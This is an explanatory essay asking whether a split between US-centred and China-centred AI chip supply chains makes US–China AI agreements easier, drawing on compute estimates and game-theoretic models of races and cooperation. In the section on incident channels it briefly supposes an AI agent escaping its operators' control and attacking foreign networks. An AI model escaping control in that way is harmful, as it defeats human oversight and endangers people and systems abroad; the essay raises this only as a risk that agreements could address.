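# Whether a two-bloc compute world makes international AI agreements easier

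## The two compute blocs and the agreements in question

AI compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Until a few years ago, nearly all of it came from a single supply chain in which American firms designed the chips, a Taiwanese firm manufactured them, and customers everywhere, including in China, bought them. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) recounts that in 2019 the US government began to cut off Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and later China in general, from some of the most powerful chips and from the machinery for making them. The Chinese government has since pushed its own firms towards Chinese chips. There are now two partly overlapping ecosystems, one centred on the United States and one on China, and each government increasingly supervises its own.

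People disagree about whether this split makes international AI agreements easier. Some think it does, because two suppliers mean two parties, who can bargain as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. Others think it makes agreements harder, because governments lose the shared bottleneck where they could have counted chips or withheld them from a country that cheats, and because neither side can see into the other's factories and data centres. Both views depend on the world having split in two, which is only partly true. Knowing how AI chips are made helps to show how far the split goes.

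### From design to finished chip

Making a chip begins with design, when engineers choose its circuits and decide how to lay out its billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Nvidia, a Californian company, leads this step in the American-centred chain, and Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Huawei leads on the Chinese side, ahead of Cambricon, Hygon and the chip arms of Alibaba (T-Head) and Baidu (Kunlunxin).

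Most of these designers own no chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, which prints the circuits onto silicon discs and cuts the discs into small rectangles called dies. The die that does the computing is called the logic die. One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). China's leading foundry, SMIC, is well behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the density of TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The density of SMIC's best process in mass production is 113 million.

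The gap comes largely from the lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, and US export controls restrict their sale to China. SMIC uses an older type and has to expose the same layer several times to get fine lines, which makes production slower and more expensive. Epoch does not expect China to have its own advanced machines before 2030.

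Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic die from sitting idle. HBM is a vertical stack of ordinary memory dies, with thousands of fine connections to the logic die beside it. Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. In China, the memory maker CXMT and the smaller XMC are only starting to produce HBM in quantity.

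The last step is packaging. A packaging plant mounts logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring connects them. A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so chipmakers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. China is strong in packaging. Firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged other companies' chips for decades, and they still have access to many of the tools for the newest bonding methods because export controls do not explicitly cover those tools.

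A step that few suppliers can perform is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can count or withhold what passes through it. Advanced lithography and HBM are the clearest examples, and TSMC's foundries are nearly as clear. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, no single country can build an advanced AI chip on its own.

### Three claims in one phrase

A compute bloc is a group of countries and firms that draw on one chip supply chain under one leading government's rules. The American-centred bloc includes Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which its chip supply depends on, and the many countries that only buy chips. The Chinese bloc consists mostly of China for now.

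"Two-bloc world" combines three claims: the two supply chains are independent of each other (separation), the blocs are of similar size (balance), and together they hold nearly all AI compute, so that no third party matters much (coverage). Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, two wholly separate chains could differ in size a hundredfold, and two equal blocs could both depend on the same three memory makers.

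### Balance

Comparisons of the two blocs usually set Huawei against Nvidia. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many, but Nvidia's chips are also much faster on average. Epoch therefore converts both totals into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and multiplying the result by the number of chips. By this measure, Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. The average Huawei chip equals about 0.6 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip nearly four. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and it reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range.

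Huawei does not publish its chip output, so Epoch infers it from the supply of memory, the scarcest input. Epoch estimates how much memory of each type Huawei can get from each source, and then how many chips of each model that memory can supply.

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Number | Memory | Likely origin of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower, cheaper type in place of HBM | CXMT, in China |
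| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM | Samsung stock from 2024; HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM | CXMT and XMC, in China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM | Smuggled |

The mix is uncertain, and Epoch calls its own smuggling figure highly speculative. The total is better supported. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, the market-research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips for 2025, which nearly matches Epoch's 800,000. IDC's count for the first six months of 2026 is 572,000. Reaching 1.5 million would take about 930,000 more in the second half, a steep increase, though the 950DT was due to enter mass production only in that half.

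Epoch sees little prospect of parity this decade. Once the foreign memory runs out, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In a deliberately generous scenario for 2030, with Chinese production of HBM up eighteenfold, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, only 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei making less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, in which a hundredfold increase on 2026 would put Huawei far ahead of Nvidia's output that year. Both sources agree that Huawei is behind, and Epoch shows how it reached its figures.

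The 4% figure is approximate because it compares the chips' rated performance and leaves out memory speed, where Huawei does relatively better. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch estimates Huawei's memory bandwidth at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them into a single fast group, with 384 in a system already on sale against 72 in Nvidia's. But its software is years less mature than Nvidia's, so less of the rated performance turns into useful work.

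Each bloc includes more than its largest company. Epoch puts Huawei at around 80% of China's own production of AI compute, which would bring the Chinese total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. If new production divides in roughly the same way, the American-centred chain will produce about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about thirty times as much as the Chinese one. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) gives Chinese vendors a larger share, about 13% of the world market, with shipments of 2.12 million chips. That appears to be a share of chips or sales, which is a poor measure of processing power.

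The gap between the compute each side has is smaller than the gap between what each makes in a year. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a ratio of about seven to one. An older Epoch AI estimate, made in May 2025 by adding up known clusters of AI chips, gave the United States three-quarters and China 15%. Segal cites those shares in *The AI Balance of Power* when calling the AI world "currently bipolar", meaning that two states far outweigh all others. That description fits Segal's count of notable AI models in 2024 (forty American, fifteen Chinese and three European) better than it fits the chips, because China's 10% of the compute is less than the share held by all countries other than the United States and China combined.

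Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Separation

China makes a thirtieth of the compute that the American-centred chain makes but holds a seventh of what America holds, mostly because much of its compute came from the other bloc. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips legally for years, and smugglers brought in more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. According to its account of the method, Epoch made one estimate from reported cases of chips leaving legal channels and another from the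 trade of vendors who resell them inside China, and the results largely overlap. Customs records also suggest smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Even the chips that count as Chinese have contained foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, an episode that RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats as a massive failure of the export controls. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before the US ban on its sale took effect. Of the 750,000 Huawei chips in the table above that use HBM in 2026, about two-thirds still use foreign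 HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year, and after that Huawei's HBM supply will depend on what CXMT and XMC can make and what smugglers can deliver.

The split is further along in the market for finished chips. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Nvidia's 34% share was down from 55% in 2025 and, by its own account, about 95% before the export controls. Huawei (28%), T-Head (7%), Cambricon (5%), Kunlunxin (4%) and Hygon (3%) together had 47%, not counting smaller Chinese firms.

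Other figures put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market close to zero. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying in 2026 that "in China, we have now dropped to zero". The brokerage Bernstein forecast a share of about 8% for the year, with Huawei at about 50%. Nvidia's outlook for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

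These numbers measure different things. Bernstein's is a forecast, and if it refers to the number of chips, it is already wrong, because the 678,000 that IDC counted in six months would be 8% only of a market of 8.5 million, more than double the 4 million of 2025. The outlook is a cautious assumption about a later quarter, made after sales of the H200, an advanced chip that Washington had cleared for export, stalled because Beijing preferred domestic chips. Huang was arguing that export controls had backfired, which gave him a reason to use a round number, and he was probably speaking of what Nvidia itself can now sell to Chinese customers. IDC counts chips that reach the Chinese market, which may include old stock, weaker models and chips sold through resellers, none of which need appear in Nvidia's accounts as current Chinese sales. Smuggling could explain some of the difference but hardly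 all of it, since Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in through 2025 is about the same as IDC's count for half a year.

This reconciliation is partly guesswork, because IDC has not said what its 34% consists of. According to a Chinese news report on the same data, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC also did not specify whether the figure includes the B200 and B300, two of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Nvidia still supplies most of the new processing power in China if a large share of the 678,000 are chips of that class, but it may supply less than Huawei does if they are mostly the H20, a model that Nvidia weakened to meet the export rules. The safest reading is that Nvidia's direct, legal business in China has almost ended, but its chips still reach the country.

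Nvidia's chips seem to matter most for the hardest work. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, reports that Chinese chips now have the majority of the market as a whole, but that Nvidia remains dominant in training the most advanced models. For example, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames buggy and poorly documented software, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. However, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and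 China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, separation has reached large-scale training sooner than DeepSeek's trouble would suggest.

Fortune (2026) reports that China plans to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. The two countries still depend on each other, though unevenly. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as the United States. But JPMorganChase, whose research centre describes the AI contest as a race between two countries, lists control over critical nodes of the hardware supply chain among China's strengths.

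Separating the two blocs further would shrink China's compute relative to America's for some years. China has a seventh as much compute as the United States, and that compute depends on foreign chips. Its own chip output in 2026 also depends partly on foreign memory. For the blocs to be both separate and equal, Chinese chipmaking would have to improve much faster than Epoch thinks likely before 2030.

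### Coverage

Coverage comes closest to being true, though how close depends on whether one counts compute by location or by owner. The United States and China have received about 82% of AI compute since 2022, but ownership is more concentrated than location suggests. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and some of that compute is abroad. The estimate relies on the dataset behind *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which does not capture every owner, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentage.

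Counted by supply chain, the two blocs cover nearly all AI compute. Anyone building a data centre in the Gulf or India must buy leading AI chips from the American-centred chain or the Chinese one. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to gain an advantage in some part of AI and so depend less on Washington and Beijing, but doubts that the poorer countries with such hopes have much chance. Taiwan and South Korea are two of the places that matter most to the American-centred chain, so Washington can use it to cover nearly everyone's chips only as long as its partners cooperate.

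### Four kinds of agreement

An "AI agreement" between the two governments could range from a telephone line to a limit on the size of an industry. Four kinds are worth distinguishing because each requires more verification than the one before. Verification means checking whether the other party is keeping its word.

The least demanding agreement sets up an incident channel, a line for warnings. American officials might use one to tell their Chinese counterparts that an AI agent had escaped its operators' control and was attacking networks abroad, so that Beijing would not mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the US government. The obvious model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two sides have almost nothing to verify except whether someone answers. A use pledge is a promise about how AI is used. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans,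 not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Checking such a promise properly would require inspecting the other side's command systems, which no nuclear power is likely to allow, so governments make such pledges where they expect to want to keep them anyway.

In a supplier agreement, the two governments jointly refuse to let others have some technology. They could agree, for example, not to let their companies sell advanced chips to armed groups or to states under sanctions. Each government would then need to know what leaves the other's territory, and customs records and captured goods give at least some evidence of that. A compute cap limits training or chips directly. It might forbid any training run above a fixed number of calculations, or limit how many H100-equivalents each side may own. To trust a cap, a government needs to know how many chips its rival has and, for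 a limit on training, how its rival is using them.

### The two arguments

The case that a two-bloc world makes agreement easier has these premises:

1. Two parties bargain more easily than many.
2. Each government can bind its own bloc.
3. Rivals with separate arsenals have made arms-control deals and kept them.

Together, these premises imply that Washington and Beijing could settle between themselves what would otherwise take a conference of dozens of states. The first premise depends on coverage, since two parties are enough only if nobody outside the deal can build a rival stock of compute. The second concerns power within each bloc, over both companies and allies. The third draws on the Cold War, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed their main treaties on nuclear forces when their arsenals were broadly similar in size. With a ratio of thirty to one in yearly output, the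 government that is behind may see a cap as a way to make its inferiority permanent.

The case that a two-bloc world makes agreement harder runs as follows:

4. Enforcement, which means making a breach cost more than it gains, needs a chokepoint that the parties share.
5. Separate supply chains remove that chokepoint.
6. Neither side can see into the other's bloc.

If all three hold, a side that cheats faces neither detection nor punishment, and the other side, knowing this, does not sign. The fifth premise is not yet fully true. Chokepoints remain as long as Huawei needs foreign HBM and SMIC cannot get advanced lithography machines, although the American side controls them and China is the one constrained, so they may not count as "shared". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* supports the sixth premise. It argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute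 without something like a rule requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers. But China's compute is only partly opaque. Epoch's estimates of Huawei's output and of the Horinger site come from satellite images, company disclosures, trade data and teardowns, all of which outsiders obtained without anyone's consent. These estimates give a fair idea of how many chips there are, but almost no idea of what the chips are doing.

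The two lists mostly address different stages of a deal. The first three premises are largely about reaching an agreement and the last three about keeping one, so both arguments could be sound, and agreements would then be easy to sign but hard to trust. The lists directly contradict each other at only one point. Washington and Moscow built their weapons from separate supply chains, with no common supplier that could have cut off either of them. If they kept their deals anyway, then enforcement can work without a shared chokepoint, and the fourth premise is false as it stands. Its defenders have to show that chips differ from missiles in a relevant way, perhaps because chips are harder to count or because a lead in AI is harder to win back once the other side has cheated. How much this matters depends on the type of agreement, since an incident channel needs no chokepoint and a compute cap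 may need one badly.

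## Whether two parties bargain more easily than many

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the best-known case for a two-party approach to AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, October 2023). They wrote that the United States and China were the only AI superpowers, because no other country had the researchers, institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. They argued that, for a short time, the two governments could therefore agree between themselves on how to prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. Kissinger and Allison wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to start by discussing the matter face to face, and expected a wider international order to follow.

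Others also assume two players but are more pessimistic. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but they sabotage each other when the game is played only once. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also describes a race between two superpowers and sees little sign of an arms-control agreement. In a 2024 essay quoted in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments alarmed enough to want a treaty would also see that economic and military predominance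 was at stake.

### Fewer parties to watch and to punish

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the classic account of why agreement gets harder as the number of states grows. "Anarchy" means that states have no government above them to enforce their promises. Each additional state has interests that the others must discover and objections that they must meet. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which two governments resolved, with the crisis of 1914, which several governments failed to resolve. A larger group is also more likely to include a bad partner, such as a government that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to carry out a threat.

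The number of parties matters most for retaliation. Two states can play tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move, so that the punishment falls on the state that cheated. Oye imagines twenty prisoners, any of whom can get all the others convicted by confessing. If one confesses and another retaliates by confessing the next time, the eighteen who kept quiet suffer too, and they may stop cooperating. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in the closing essay of the same 1985 collection, add that someone must be willing to punish. In a large group, each member would rather leave that to the others. If only two states have signed, the wronged state has no one else to rely on.

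If every party watches every other, two parties have 2 monitoring relationships and eight have 56 (8 × 7). If each party independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that nobody cheats is about 90% (0.95²) with two parties and 66% (0.95⁸) with eight.

Both comparisons are a little exaggerated. Eight states could share one team of inspectors, which would visit eight countries. A breach by one of eight may also matter less than a breach by one of two, depending on the agreement. If one member of an eight-country incident channel fails to pass on warnings, the other seven still receive each other's. Under a compute cap, however, one secret training run could give a cheater the advantage the cap was supposed to prevent.

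Leaving countries out also has drawbacks. Oye points out that a smaller group usually has less to gain from cooperating, and that outsiders who suffer from a deal may try to undermine it. Two countries can lower tariffs for each other without involving anyone else, but they cannot run an embargo alone, because a single outside supplier can sell the target what it needs. A supplier agreement on AI chips would have the same weakness if a country outside the two blocs could make them, but for now nearly all leading chips come from the blocs' supply chains.

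Having only two parties helps less with settling the terms of a deal. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future affects bargaining and enforcement differently. States that expect to deal with each other for decades have good reason to keep an agreement, but they also have reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with the result. Even with no other parties involved, Washington and Beijing would have plenty to hold out over in negotiating a compute cap. Given America's sevenfold lead, equal limits would require a large American sacrifice, and proportional limits would lock in China's inferiority.

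### Caring about the gap

A state's relative gains are what it gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. If a deal is worth ten to one government and fifteen to another, both are better off, but the first falls five behind. It may refuse the deal if it fears what the other will do with the difference. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argues that such fears impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two competitors. With several rivals, a state that refuses a good deal with one risks falling behind the others, which go on making deals.

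A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two governments have agreed on a compute cap and decide in every round whether to keep it. A government scores 4 if it cheats alone, 3 if both comply, 2 if both cheat and 1 if it complies while the other cheats. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government scores higher by cheating whatever the other does, but both score higher if both comply than if both cheat. Now suppose each government wants to maximize its own score minus r times its rival's. At r = 0 it ignores its rival's score, and at r = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two scores.

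Suppose also that once one government cheats, neither ever complies again. Whether a government gains from cheating overall then depends on the discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. At r = 0, cheating gains 1 point immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). At r = 0.5, it gains 2 points immediately (3.5 instead of 1.5) and loses half a point in every later round (1 instead of 1.5). In general, the agreement holds if the discount factor is at least (1 + 2r)/(2 + r).

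Suppose n states, where n is more than two, make deals in pairs, and each divides its rivalry, r, equally among the others. Each state then applies r/(n − 1) to any one rival, and the same formula gives a lower minimum.

| Rivalry (r) | Minimum discount factor, two states | Three states | Five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

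At r = 1, two states have nothing to gain from a deal, because anything that helps one hurts the other equally. Three states with the same total rivalry could still cooperate if they were patient.

The minimum discount factor also limits how long cheating can go unnoticed. Suppose a government gives each year 0.9 of the weight of the year before. If it does not care about relative gains, it will keep the agreement even when the other side would need six years to discover a breach and respond. At r = 0.5, it will keep the agreement only if discovery and response take no more than two years. Like impatience, the possibility that one side wins the AI race outright before the next round lowers the discount factor. If governments put that chance at 25% per round, the discount factor cannot exceed 0.75, which is too low for two states at r = 0.5 but high enough for three.

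Oye suggests dividing a large deal into small steps, so that a side gains little from any one breach and the other can soon respond. This works only if each side can see whether the other has carried out each step. Repeated dealings may not help at all if the rivals can do worse things to each other than cheat. In the RAND model, repeated play, the prospect of decisive new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all increase the pressure to compete.

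Oye's argument is mostly about how many governments must take part in an agreement, while Snidal's is about how many real rivals a state has. Snidal sees an advantage in larger numbers because a state with several rivals can worry less about the gains of each one. Inviting Britain and India to negotiations between Washington and Beijing would add parties to monitor, but it would hardly make the American government less worried about China. Both arguments therefore favour a small negotiation in a world that already has two leading AI powers. In a world of five comparable AI powers, relative gains would be less of a problem, but monitoring and assigning blame would be harder, and the theory does not show which effect would be larger.

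Snidal's conclusion is also contested. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the argument they are meant to answer, that states fear a rival's gains because of what the rival might do with them later. Robert Powell had argued in 1991 that this fear depends on whether the rival could turn its gains into an advantage in a war worth fighting. If Powell is right, r should vary within US–China relations, from high for technology that could decide a war to low for technology that could not.

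The type of agreement also matters. Snidal finds that relative gains are much less important when the underlying problem is not a prisoner's dilemma. An incident channel probably doesn't involve one. If both countries suffer equally when a warning goes unanswered, neither gains an advantage by ignoring it, so even strongly competitive governments have a reason to answer. A compute cap is the opposite case, because a government that secretly exceeds it gains more of what the two are competing over.

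*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to AI. A country's security is its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that it locks the world into a dangerous race. But the formula has no term for an AI disaster. If the rivalry coefficient is below one, two countries that slow down equally both lose security by this measure, so neither has a reason to agree to it. Oye calls that situation Deadlock and warns against mistaking it for a failure to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would gain from mutual restraint, and with AI that gain would mostly be a lower risk of disaster.

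### A stable world without agreements

During the Cold War, political scientists argued about whether two great powers are safer than several. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Kenneth Waltz argued that two are safer because neither superpower could dismiss any part of the world as someone else's concern, so each responded quickly to the other's moves, before they could add up to something worth a large war. He saw the Cold War's frequent crises as a good sign, because they showed that both sides were paying attention. Waltz (2000) added that with more great powers, it is harder to compare their strength and to judge how well their coalitions will hold together.

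Karl Deutsch and David Singer reached the opposite conclusion in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, also from 1964. They argued that a state with one rival can give it full attention, while a state with four equal rivals can give each only a quarter, which they thought too little to sustain many serious quarrels. Similarly, they argued that when one of two powers arms, the other must assume that every new weapon is aimed at it, but among several powers each can assume that only some are. The division of r among several rivals in the worked game follows the same logic. Deutsch and Singer conceded that a system of many powers might destroy itself in the long run, but they still judged a tight two-power system less stable.

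This dispute has only a limited bearing on AI agreements, because a stable system doesn't necessarily make agreement easy. For Waltz, a stable system was one that lasted and in which states adjusted to each other without a great war. He expected the superpowers to achieve this by watching each other and relying on their own strength, neither of which requires a treaty. The Cold War was bipolar from the late 1940s, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963. Waltz could therefore be right about war even if agreement is hard. Constant attention to a single rival makes cheating easier to notice, but it also makes governments resent every advantage a deal would give that rival.

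### Racing to build dangerous AI

A developer in a hurry may skip precautions and cause a disaster that harms its competitors too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this risk. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

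A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The model then works out the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. If no team knows any capability, even its own, and μ is less than e times the number of teams, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by that product. If μ is larger, all of them choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

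| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely with more teams in every row of the table, but it can become less likely when teams know only their own capability, enmity is moderate and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the probability of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in those conditions and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

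Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that fragmentation is dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and a disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers can help in some circumstances.

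These results favor a small number of developers, but a world with two blocs still has many. Nvidia's customers in the United States include several competing laboratories, and China has competing laboratories of its own. A deal between two governments would reduce the number of racers to two only if each government could control the companies on its side.

### Knowing what the rival has

The table also shows that, with two teams, the probability of disaster rises from 0% to 42% as they learn more about each other, which complicates the case for verification. A team that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team with a large lead can be careful. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to full safety, so a small lead means very little safety.

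Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, trace part of Armstrong and colleagues' result to the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. In their own model, two states compete and the one with the better score is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on how decisive small leads are. States that learn they are close together cut safety, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. If the race is not very decisive, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues' result still holds in highly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

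Neither model allows the two sides to make a deal and respond when one of them breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, do allow responses over time. They model two firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can race, pause or develop at any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

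In this model, α measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β how fast it shrinks with its rival's. In the simplest case, the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent restraint cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, a strategy of restraint can sustain itself and unconditional racing cannot. Between those two values, either can. Each firm then does what it expects the other to do, so an agreement could change the outcome by changing what they expect.

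Stronger rivalry made cooperation harder in the compute-cap game, but it makes cooperation easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, restraint becomes possible at a risk of 0.5. If β rises to 1.5, so that each firm's progress hurts the other more, restraint becomes possible at a risk of 0.25. This is because firms that race side by side cancel out more of each other's gains while the danger remains. The two results differ because the players regard a shared loss differently. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care about their own profits, so they want to avoid a disaster that hurts both equally, whereas a government that cared only about being ahead would not mind one. The prospects for a two-party deal therefore depend heavily on whether both governments believe that advanced AI could do them serious harm, whoever builds it.

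Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. When a firm can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, a cheater can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint holds only if that delay is short enough. With the same numbers as before (β = 1), raising the risk from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest delay at which restraint holds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that when the danger is high, firms would stop if their rivals stopped, but if they cannot see each other clearly, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give up.

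Information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but useful in Fudenberg and Koh's, largely because only Fudenberg and Koh's players can use it to respond to a breach. Governments with an agreement can do this too, so the case for transparency is stronger for them, although inspections may also reveal military secrets that a rival could exploit.

### Bargaining across a wide gap

Armstrong and colleagues draw all teams' capabilities from the same range, and Fudenberg and Koh's clearest results concern firms that start out equal, but the United States and China have unequal compute. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, the effect of a gap between rivals depends on their enmity. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is not very capable, the trailing rival does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues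 summarise the model as showing that a wider gap lowers the danger when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

The scarce experimental evidence also gives some reason to worry about the side that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe moves brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a greater chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Participants did not know when the race would end, because each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last. Falling behind led them to take more risks. However, the setback threatened only the player who had taken the risk, and governments with large staffs may behave differently from volunteers.

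A technological gap also gives the two sides something to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The arrangement resembles the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer. But when technological leadership brings large rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is moderate, because a country that has nearly caught up has little reason to stop and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

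## What US–Soviet arms control shows

US–Soviet arms control is the obvious historical test of a two-party approach, because the two countries were bitter rivals and still agreed to limit weapons they were competing to build. They did so without a shared chokepoint, since each had its own weapons supply chain.

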